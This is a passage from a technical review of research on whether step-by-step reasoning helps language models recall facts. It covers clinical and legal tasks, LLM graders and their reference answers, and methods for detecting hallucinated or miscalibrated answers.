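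The record already contains most of the information a model needs for these tasks. The model also needs some stored knowledge, such as that "plt" means platelet count, but writing down related facts won't help it work out whether a patient still has a condition mentioned in an old note. It may also drop or change a detail each time it restates the record. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether a chain of thought helps a model recall medical knowledge.

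Wu and colleagues blame the losses on errors that build up in longer chains and on reasoning that strays from the medical content of the record. When they sorted responses by trace length, GPT-4o's loss grew from roughly 5% for the shortest traces to 15% for the longest. They compared each group with direct answers to the same items, so the loss isn't simply due to harder records producing longer traces. Still, a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, which would make length a symptom of the errors rather than their cause. Losses were smaller when the trace mentioned more of the medical concepts in the record. Traces that ended in wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations.

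For three difficult tasks, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 look for errors in the traces. It flagged 7.7% of GPT-4o's traces and 25.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's for claims that neither the record nor medical knowledge supported. A clinician who reviewed a sample of 200 agreed with nearly all the errors o3 had flagged, but that agreement doesn't show how many errors o3 missed. The clinician also noticed that models sometimes treated a past condition as a current one.

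These errors don't fully account for the losses. Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model, left out important facts in 87.8% of its traces, compared with 1.7% for GPT-4o, yet the two models' scores across all 87 tasks fell by similar proportions (9.3% and 8.0%). Formatting may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues restricted one analysis to models that gave a valid answer more than 90% of the time when asked to reason, which suggests that some models often failed to give one.

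Their full results also include a comparison that favours reasoning. They ran six Qwen3 models with built-in thinking on and off, and the table shows four of them.

| Model | Thinking off, direct | Thinking off, step by step | Thinking on, direct | Thinking on, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | **41.6** | 40.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | **41.0** | 34.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 36.2 | 36.9 | **40.9** | 39.4 |
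| Qwen3 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | **40.0** | 37.1 |

With the direct prompt, thinking raised the scores of all six models by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Also asking a thinking model to explain itself step by step removed some or all of that gain. These models did best on clinical text with thinking on and a prompt that asked only for the answer. The title's claim that chain of thought fails in clinical text therefore applies to the step-by-step instruction, not to reasoning in general.

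### Medical examination questions

Examination questions depend more on stored knowledge. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) gave InstructGPT three sets of multiple-choice questions. The table compares direct answers with the average for five versions of the step-by-step instruction.

| Test set | What the question contains | Direct | Step by step |
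|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE (US licensing exam) | A description of a patient | 46.0 | 46.1 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | A short question | 44.0 | 40.4 |
| PubMedQA | The abstract of a research paper | 73.2 | 59.9 |

Accuracy fell most on PubMedQA, the only set that supplies a text containing the evidence for the answer. That fits the results for patient records. But the instruction didn't help InstructGPT recall medical facts in 2022 either. Compared with a direct question, it made no difference on the licensing exam and lowered accuracy on the short questions.

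To see what went wrong, a medical expert on the team marked 50 of the chains for the licensing exam. For recall, reasoning and reading separately, the expert noted whether a chain contained at least one success and whether it contained at least one failure, so a chain could count as both a success and a failure on the same skill. The table gives the number of chains.

| Found at least once in the chain | 16 chains with right answers | 34 chains with wrong answers |
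|---|---|---|
| Correct recall of knowledge | 14 | 22 |
| Wrong or missing knowledge | 4 | 25 |
| Correct reasoning step | 15 | 20 |
| Wrong reasoning step | 2 | 29 |
| Correct reading of the question | 16 | 29 |
| Misreading of the question | 1 | 17 |

A correctly recalled medical fact was weak evidence that the answer was right, because 22 of the 34 wrong answers also came with one. The absence of mistakes was stronger evidence. Of the 19 chains without a wrong reasoning step, 14 led to the right answer (74%). Of the 21 without a gap or error in knowledge, 12 did (57%). A doctor reviewing a chain would learn more by looking for a bad step than by checking that the model recalled a correct fact. These counts come from one expert and a small sample. The sample was harder than the full test, since InstructGPT answered only 32% of the sampled questions correctly.

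One question was which factor most strongly indicates a poor prognosis for a nine-year-old with leukaemia and a chromosomal abnormality called t(9;22). With one version of the instruction, InstructGPT wrote that children generally have a better prognosis than adults and that this abnormality is associated with a poor one, and it correctly chose the abnormality. With another version, "Let's think step by step like a medical expert", it wrote that children under ten are much more likely to relapse, and chose the child's age. The model had evidently stored the relevant fact, since it produced it with the first prompt, but with the second it produced a false statement instead.

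Two later studies separate knowledge from reasoning on a larger scale. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) extracts the factual claims from each step of a model's reasoning, checks them against outside sources, and separately scores how informative the reasoning is. On four of five medical benchmarks, the knowledge score tracked accuracy more closely than the reasoning score did.

*Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) sorts questions, rather than steps, into those that test knowledge and those that require complex reasoning. A classifier that agreed with experts on 81% of its labels labelled only 32.8% of the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks as requiring complex reasoning. Models did worse on these questions; HuatuoGPT-o1, for example, scored 44.8% on them and 56.9% on knowledge questions.

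These findings are compatible. If two-thirds of the questions mainly test knowledge, a model's overall score will depend largely on what it knows, even though reasoning questions are harder. A high score on a medical benchmark is therefore better evidence that a model can recall medical facts than that it can reason about a patient.

The same study started the models' responses with a wrong answer and then had them reconsider. MedReason, a medical model, dropped from 50.4% to 24.4%. Larger general models and those trained with reinforcement learning held up better. So a medical model can store the right knowledge and still fail to use it once a wrong answer is in its context, much like the models in the snowballing experiments.

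### Recalling the law

A legal answer often depends on a single rule or case, which a reader can look up. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked models specific questions about randomly chosen US federal court cases and checked the answers against court records. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The models did better on Supreme Court cases than on those from lower courts, as you would expect if they recall widely discussed facts more easily. They also often accepted false premises in the questions. These models are now out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

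In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. All three scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When the researchers had another model grade the exam, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners' marks.

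An example from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) suggests how such differences can arise. An essay for the Thai bar exam reached an acceptable conclusion and cited Section 1023, but left out Section 1023/1, which makes an exception for people who acted in good faith. One human examiner called the missing section decisive and gave the essay 1.0. Two others gave it 7.0 and 8.0. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6.0 and 5.5.

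All three model graders mentioned the omission in their explanations, and one described the section as decisive for the case. They still placed the essay in a band for correct answers with acceptable reasoning. Having a grader write down the relevant rule would not have changed much here, because the disagreement was about how many marks to deduct for the omission. The human examiners disagreed about that even more than the models did, so nobody can tell from this essay which grade was right.

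Checking a short legal answer is easier. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two people used the official answers and the relevant documents to review a model's grading of GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. The model's grades matched theirs in 88.3% of cases. It accepted only about 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they weren't specific enough. A developer using this grader would therefore underestimate GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions.

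### How a grader can write its own reference

When a model grades an answer $c$ to a question $q$, the simplest method draws a verdict $v$ directly. A grader can also write some text $k$ first, which makes the procedure much like generated-knowledge prompting:

$$v \sim p(v \mid q, c) \qquad \text{or} \qquad k \sim p(k \mid q), \quad v \sim p(v \mid q, c, k).$$

The text $k$ may consist of relevant facts, a list of criteria, or the grader's own reference answer. For the Thai essay, the facts would include the content of Section 1023/1, and a criterion could specify how many marks to take off for omitting it. A reference answer would apply the section to the case.

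Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested reference answers written by the grader itself. In their sample prompt, Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 more and bakes a pie with 5. The prompt includes the grader's own earlier solution, which ends in 17, as the reference, along with the answer under review, which ends in 11. The grader must solve the problem again, compare its result with both answers, and end with a verdict of correct or incorrect. The comparison exposes the mistake because the reference is right.

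A wrong reference has the opposite effect. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking off, grades two other models' answers to the question of when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, to which its own answer was 2019 instead of 2018:

1. The grader answers the question itself and writes "2019".
2. The program puts "2019" into the grading prompt as the reference answer.
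3. One model has answered "2018". This differs from the reference, so the grader marks it incorrect.
4. Another model has answered "2019". This matches the reference, so the grader marks it correct.

Both verdicts are wrong, though the comparison given for each looks reasonable. The second error is especially likely when a model grades its own answers or those of a closely related model, since related models may well share the false belief.

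It is safer for the grader to write its reference before it sees the other model's reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested what happens when a grader reads that reasoning. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of answers when it saw only the answers and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning behind them. About 36% of the answers were right. Agreement with the correct verdicts fell from 54.6% to 41.2% because the reasoning made the grader accept many more wrong answers.

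### Questions the grader can't answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can grade answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, each with a reference answer. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and people marked each response three times. The financial professionals marked the responses to the finance questions.

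Five of the models then served as graders. In one task, they saw a right and a wrong response to the same question and had to choose the right one. They did this with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person. The researchers measured agreement with the human markers by Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The table separates the questions a grader had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

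| Grader | Answered correctly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | **0.92** | 0.30 | 0.16 | **0.83** |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | **0.93** | 0.39 | 0.35 | **0.92** |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | **0.91** | −0.08 | −0.08 | **0.75** |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | **0.78** | 0.21 | 0.14 | **0.63** |

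Without a reference answer, GPT-4o graded well on questions it could answer itself and poorly on those it couldn't. Using its own answer as the reference made it better on the first group and worse on the second. A human-written reference raised agreement on the questions it had got wrong from 0.30 to 0.83, so it could compare answers well once it had a correct one to compare them with.

When the graders judged one response at a time, the gap remained, but the effect of their own references was less consistent. With its own reference, Llama's kappa fell from 0.61 to 0.54 on questions it had answered correctly and rose from 0.13 to 0.23 on the others. The margins of error were as large as ±0.10, so these changes may be noise.

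Krumdick and colleagues also tested references that a person had edited to make them wrong. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the five graders' average kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with wrong ones. References from unrelated questions gave a kappa of 0.50, so a nearly right reference does more harm than an irrelevant one. GPT-4o's own answers, once people had confirmed that they were correct, worked almost as well as human references (0.61), so a model can write the references if someone checks them.

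MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed these 40 answers, found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15, and had to correct those 15 before running their own tests.

Lin and colleagues' results seem at first to conflict with these. They tested 11 graders on 21 tasks and found only a weak link between answering a question correctly and correctly grading another model's answer to it. After they adjusted for whether the graded answer was right, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases.

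The adjustment matters because most graders leaned towards accepting answers. On average, the share of answers the graders accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was right. A grader that accepts nearly everything will do well when the answers are right, whatever it knows about the subject. This tendency also makes grading look easier on questions the grader can answer, because other models tend to get those right too.

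Putting the grader's own answer in the prompt raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU Pro, this improved grading only for models that could answer more than half of the questions themselves. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' main finding, since a self-written reference makes the quality of the grading depend on what the grader can recall, which is a handicap when the grader doesn't know the subject. A developer should therefore test the grader on questions from the same field with known answers before using self-written references.

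### What a supplied reference can and can't fix

Relevant facts can help a grader even without a reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured graders by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on right and on wrong answers, so a grader that accepts every answer scores 0.5. On a set of 500 pairs, a grader scored 0.645 without help, 0.852 with relevant knowledge in its prompt and 0.919 with the reference answer. The researchers supplied this knowledge, so the gain of about 0.2 is better treated as a rough upper limit on what facts written by the grader itself would add.

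The reference did better partly because a right answer repeats it, so the grader only has to match the two. But a text can have many good summaries, so a good one may not match the reference. In a separate test on 310 summaries, giving the grader a reference summary seemed to make it flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

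Short answers can also be correct without matching the reference answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that graders given only a reference answer give low scores to correct answers that it omits. For example, an answer may be less precise than the reference, or name a different item when several are acceptable. Averaging the scores of several graders won't fix this if they all use the same incomplete reference.

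A grader may also ignore its reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, told 13 models to grade answers only by comparing them with a reference, then replaced the reference with a false one, so that an answer matching the false reference should have passed. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the false reference was a random answer of the same type, and the model often rejected answers that clearly matched it. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

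Asking for a chain of thought didn't solve the problem, but built-in thinking helped a lot. Qwen3-30B fell by 49.3 points on the same test, while its thinking version fell by 13.8. Without thinking, larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones, perhaps because the larger models had stored the true answers more firmly.

A grader that ignores a false reference may judge the answer correctly, and Krumdick and colleagues saw graders override wrong references in this way. Ignoring the reference is a problem when a fact has changed since the model's training, because the grader may then rely on its outdated knowledge and reject a correct new answer.

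Lee and colleagues' results are fairly reassuring about the more worrying case, in which the grader has a false belief and the reference is true. On questions where the grader's own answer differed from the original reference, the grader did about as well with that reference as when its own answer replaced it. GPT-4o's high agreement when it had human references for questions it got wrong is also reassuring. A model that is wrong about a fact may hold its belief less firmly than one that is right, so a reference can override it more easily.

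### Whether reasoning improves grading

Krumdick and colleagues let the graders reason before every verdict and decided each final verdict by a vote over five attempts. The graders still did badly when they lacked the answer. Reasoning can help a grader check a calculation, but it can't provide a fact the grader doesn't have.

Direct comparisons of graders with and without thinking mostly agree with this. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters choose the better of two responses, with thinking on and off. Thinking helped most with mathematics and code, where the grader can verify each step. It helped little with knowledge and safety, where it sometimes made the grading worse. The graders usually gave the same verdict on factual questions with or without thinking. In some failures, thinking led the grader to consider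 things irrelevant to the question.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Thinking made small Qwen3 models more accurate graders overall and less sensitive to several biases, and it did so more efficiently than using elaborate prompts with models that did not think. The difference may come from the mixture of tasks, since gains in mathematics and code alone can raise an average over many subjects. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests graders that also read images, likewise found larger gains on reasoning problems with checkable answers than on open-ended writing. Smaller models gained more than larger ones.

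These studies didn't test the strongest models of late 2026. Those models can answer far more questions, so they should need outside references less often. But people also use them to grade answers to harder questions and answers from newer models, where they are more likely to lack the knowledge they need.

### Two uses in training

Developers also use elicited text when they train models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had a model choose the less harmful of two responses according to a written principle. They used those choices to train a second model to score responses, then used its scores to train an assistant. In one version, the first model reasoned after the phrase "Let's think step-by-step" before choosing.

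The researchers tested the graders on 438 comparisons for which they already had a preferred response. The graders were more accurate when they reasoned before answering. Crowdworkers also compared the finished assistants, and found the one trained with step-by-step labels slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained without them.

Once the grader had written an argument for one response, it usually gave that response a probability close to 1, though this certainty was evidently a poor guide to how much better the response was. These extreme labels made the assistant's behaviour too extreme, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

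*Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, uses recall more directly. A model first answers prompts that include the relevant safety policy and refers to that policy in its reasoning. Another model, also given the policy, filters out poor responses. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so it learns to recall the rules in its reasoning before it responds. A further stage of reinforcement learning rewards responses that follow the policy.

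Guan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's o1 models resisted attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers, and how often they refused harmless requests. The o1 models did better than GPT-4o on both measures, whereas safety training often improves one while worsening the other. When the researchers left the safety examples out of one of the two training stages, the results fell between those of the full method and those of no safety training, so both stages contributed.

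These tests measured the model's behaviour, and good behaviour doesn't prove that the model recalled the policy accurately. But the developers know exactly which text the model should recall, so they can compare the rules in a trace with the written policy line by line. This is rarely possible for a fact that a model picked up from trillions of tokens of training text.

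## Checking whether an elicited statement is recalled or invented

Most facts can't be compared with a written policy, so users need other ways to tell whether a model recalled a statement or made it up. They can use the model alone, by sampling more answers, asking it about its own statement, or measuring its confidence, or they can check the statement against an outside source.

### Repeated sampling

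A model that can't recall a fact will often give a different answer each time it is asked. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) base a measure on this variation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They use "confabulation" only for false answers that vary arbitrarily like this, a narrower sense than usual.

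Their method samples ten answers to a question. Another model groups answers that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. In the simplest version, if a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

Suppose we ask three models when the Earth is closest to the Sun, and each gives ten answers. The correct answer is early January. The counts are hypothetical.

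| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| January 10 times | 0 |
| January 6 times, July 3 times, March once | 1.30 |
| July 10 times | 0 |

The middle figure is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.1 × 3.322. Its high value correctly indicates uncertainty in the second model's answers. But the third model scores the same as the first, because it repeats a common misconception every time. Low entropy therefore shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is true. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't cover errors a model has learned consistently from its training data.

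The tests of semantic entropy covered six models and five sets of questions, without supplying any documents. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 being no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, so in about a fifth of such pairs the wrong answer looked more certain than the right one. Entropy over the exact wording averaged 0.691, and asking the model to judge whether its answer was true averaged 0.698. The models are old, but semantic entropy worked about equally well from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

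The grouping step can also fail. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged a confabulation. In expert fields the opposite mistake may matter more, since careless grouping could merge different answers such as G12C and G12D.

For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 separate claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and compared them with the claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true.

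In generated-knowledge prompting, it is important to resample the knowledge statements as well as the final answer. If a program writes one list of facts and then samples ten answers with that list in the prompt, a false fact in the list could make all ten agree on a wrong answer.

### Questioning the model about its own statement

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own draft. In their example, a user asks for politicians born in New York:

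1. The model drafts a list that includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It writes a question to check each name, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers the questions, giving Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It writes a new list without the names that failed the check.

On 56 list questions of this kind, 17% of the names in Llama 65B's ordinary lists were right. Chain-of-verification raised this to 29% when the model answered the checking questions with its draft in the prompt, and to 36% when it answered them in a separate prompt without the draft. Leaving out the draft helps because a model tends to repeat its earlier mistakes when they are in the prompt.

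Most of this improvement came from deleting names. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right ones also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. On another set of closed-book questions with several answers each, however, the method raised the share of right answers that the model found from 38% to 46%. Zero-shot chain of thought could not replace checking, since adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the number of wrong names Llama 2 70B listed per question from 3.93 to 8.92.

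A weakness is that the same weights produce both the draft and the answers to the checking questions. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that chain-of-verification may confirm wrong answers without outside data, especially in specialised fields such as engineering.

### Why a model can judge facts it can't produce

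Self-checking can work because models often recognise a fact more easily than they recall it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this gap arises by training eight small open models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to judge whether a statement of a fact was true before they could produce the fact. When training continued on unrelated facts, they kept the ability to judge longer than the ability to produce.

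The researchers found a similar gap in GPT-5.4. When they asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When they gave it a score to judge, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones.

These rates give a rough idea of what self-checking could achieve. Suppose GPT-5.4 writes 100 scores, of which 50 are right, and then judges each one in a new request. It would accept 40 of the 50 right scores and 6 of the 50 wrong ones, so 87% of the accepted scores would be right. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers supplied the false scores in the test, and a model may well be more likely to accept its own mistakes.

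Facts that change are a particular problem for yes-or-no checks. When Davidson and colleagues trained their small models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as true. Frontier models showed traces of the same problem with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting another song from the top ten. A yes-or-no check could therefore approve an outdated law or drug dose that the model would no longer give if asked directly.

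More reasoning effort made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. It didn't close the gap between producing facts and judging them.

Using a second model as the judge helps less when the two models tend to make the same errors. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90% accurate on questions about stock market data, but they both got the same question wrong more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

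### Checking one claim at a time

A sentence may contain several claims, only one of which is false. In *Lie to Me*, Kale and Alfeo (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash split each response into simple claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object, before the response was checked. This improved the accuracy of several self-checking methods by an average of 6.8% in relative terms. The researchers chose the cut-off that worked best for each method, so the accuracy scores are best cases. But a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off also improved, by 7.5%, which suggests that the splitting itself helps.

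Their method averages the scores for the separate facts, which can hide a low score on the one that matters. If a model gives four facts a confidence of 0.95 and the decisive fact 0.10, the average is 0.78. Using the lowest score, 0.10, would flag the response. The lowest score is the safer choice when every fact matters, although it will reject more good responses as responses get longer.

The order of judging and explaining also matters. In *Long-form Hallucination Detection with Self-elicitation*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested SelfElicit, a method in which the model labels a statement true, false or not sure before explaining why. The program stores the explanations, checks them for contradictions, and supplies relevant ones when the model judges later statements. In one case, a model wrote that the medicines Dermovate and Daivonex were common treatments for psoriasis, and later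 that they weren't recognised treatments. At least one of these claims must be false, so the contradiction is a useful warning even without an outside source.

The table shows AUROC for detecting false sentences in English medical text. All the methods ended with the same true-or-false prompt.

| Model | Label directly | Chain of thought | Chain-of-verification | SelfElicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
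| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.762 | 0.596 | 0.500 | **0.803** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.724 | 0.666 | 0.699 | **0.773** |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.560 | 0.686 | **0.703** | 0.682 |

The small open models did worse when they reasoned or asked themselves questions (chain-of-verification) before judging a statement, but both methods helped GPT-4o mini. Whether chain-of-verification helps detect false statements therefore depends on the model, so a developer should test it with the one they plan to use.

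Liu, Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4 assess the statements Qwen1.5-7B wrote while checking. Those written during a chain of thought were the least factual, and those written after giving a label were more reliable. In Zhang and colleagues' snowballing experiments, by contrast, answering first led models to invent false explanations. But those questions took several steps to answer, whereas judging a single medical statement mostly needs recognition.

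### Confidence before and after reasoning

A program can also estimate confidence from a single response, either by reading the probability the model assigned to its answer or by prompting the model to state a confidence level. Reasoning affects these two measures differently.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The table compares results without and with a zero-shot chain of thought.

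| Model and test set | Accuracy (%) | AUROC of answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 97.7 | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.2 → 95.0 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 80.8 → 91.6 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4 → 87.9 | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, CommonsenseQA | 59.3 → 72.4 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | 54.6 → 77.4 | 0.72 → 0.64 |

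The models gave more right answers, but their probabilities became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Once a trace states that the answer is B, "B" is a very likely next token, whether or not the reasoning was sound. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar explanation for models that read images, saying that after reasoning, the probability of an answer mostly reflects how well it agrees with the trace.

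*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports the most extreme result. Uncertainty in the answer of an image-reading Qwen3 model detected errors with an AUROC of 0.899, but in the thinking version of the model this fell to 0.492, no better than guessing. Signals taken from the reasoning trace still detected errors. The study covered only two model families.

Detection can get worse without more errors getting through. On MMLU, Llama's error rate fell from 19% to 8%, leaving far fewer errors to detect. The remaining errors may also have been harder to detect because reasoning had already fixed the easy ones.

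In a larger experiment, Cheng and colleagues combined eight detection methods with different models, prompts and test sets. Detection got worse after a chain of thought in 440 of 768 combinations (57%), though this count doesn't show how much worse. A method that asks the model to judge its answer got worse in 68 of 96 cases, while two methods that compare the meanings of repeated samples got worse in 48 and 56. The sampling methods therefore seem somewhat less likely to get worse, at least with these models, most of which had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

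When a model was prompted to reason about what Walter Matthau's first film was, it gave a wrong answer with the phrase "Based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling produced the right answer, *The Kentuckian*, in 3 of 15 attempts with one method and 1 of 20 with another. The disagreement among the samples was a warning, although a majority vote would have missed the right answer.

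Stated confidence can also improve with reasoning. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base. They measured calibration, meaning how closely confidence matches accuracy. Their main measure, expected calibration error, puts answers into groups by stated confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert.$$

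Here $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall into group $b$. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, the error is 0.20. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The table shows closed-book results for three of them, with the ordinary model first.

| Models | TriviaQA: accuracy (%) | TriviaQA: ECE | NonambigQA: accuracy (%) | NonambigQA: ECE |
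|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.8 → 72.7 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 51.7 → 49.1 | 0.297 → 0.195 |
| GLM-4-32B → GLM-Z1-32B | 81.4 → 82.4 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 64.0 → 57.0 | 0.246 → 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B → EXAONE-Deep-32B | 71.5 → 68.7 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 51.1 → 45.2 | 0.302 → 0.288 |

On NonambigQA, the harder set, all three reasoning models were less accurate but better calibrated than the ordinary ones, so greater knowledge can't explain the improvement. Yoon and colleagues found that it came from considering alternatives and going back over earlier steps. Calibration errors of 0.195 to 0.288 are still large, so a stated confidence of 90% is hard to trust on difficult questions.

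The ordinary models in this study also reasoned step by step, so the study doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning. It also doesn't show that longer thinking keeps improving calibration. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that deeper reasoning made models more confident on questions they got wrong at every depth. Calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini between its low and high settings, and by 2 points for Claude.

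*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) offers a partial check on this overconfidence. It reports that longer traces tend to come with both lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, so an unusually long trace may be a warning sign. Some filters based on token probabilities may mostly be detecting trace length, since *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) attributes much of their success to it.

Asking the model for its confidence both before and after thinking may help. *CALIBER* (2026) treats the estimate before thinking as the chance that the model can answer the question correctly, and the estimate after thinking as the chance that its answer is right. This improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. A program could use the first estimate to decide whether to search and the second to decide whether to answer.

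### Checking claims by search

Only outside evidence can expose a false statement that a model produces consistently. Gekhman and colleagues audited reasoning traces by searching for each stated fact separately. They counted only complete statements that make sense on their own, such as "Neil Armstrong was born on August 5, 1930", and left out names, search plans and comments about the question.

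Chen and colleagues used a similar method in *Beyond Factuality*, but scored whole passages. For each sentence $s_i$, they retrieved several pieces of evidence $e_{i,j}$ and used a language model to estimate how well each one supported the sentence. The passage's score was

$$S = \min_i \max_j \text{support}(s_i, e_{i,j}).$$

Each sentence is scored on its best evidence, and the passage gets the score of its worst sentence, because an average could hide a decisive error.

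If a program samples ten traces with five facts each, checking every fact takes 50 search requests for one question, minus any duplicates. Checking only the facts that could change the answer would take far fewer.

Search may find no evidence, or evidence that is out of date or wrong. Checking each fact separately will also miss a bad inference from true facts, as in the chain of thought that started with a child's room and ended with the answer "house".

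Still, access to evidence can matter far more than extra thinking. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models chose the right level 48.7% of the time, and longer thinking made them more overconfident. With search, accuracy reached 89.3%. These questions suit search especially well because a model can look up how confident the experts were.

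### What filtering gains

Gekhman and colleagues used their checks to estimate how much accuracy would improve if a program kept only the better traces. The table shows the probability, averaged over the questions, that a randomly chosen kept trace leads to the right answer.

| Traces kept | SimpleQA-Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Traces that state facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
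| Traces that state facts, all of them correct | **31.3** | **59.8** |

On SimpleQA-Verified, about two-thirds of the gain came from dropping traces that contained no facts, which doesn't require search. Keeping only traces with correct facts added another 1.1 points, but this filter relied on search to check the facts. A system that can search for every fact in a trace can also search for the answer, and the simulation didn't test whether that would work better.

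The simulation may also overstate what a practical system could gain. It left out questions for which none of the 100 traces passed the filter. A system with only five or ten traces per question would more often have none that passed.

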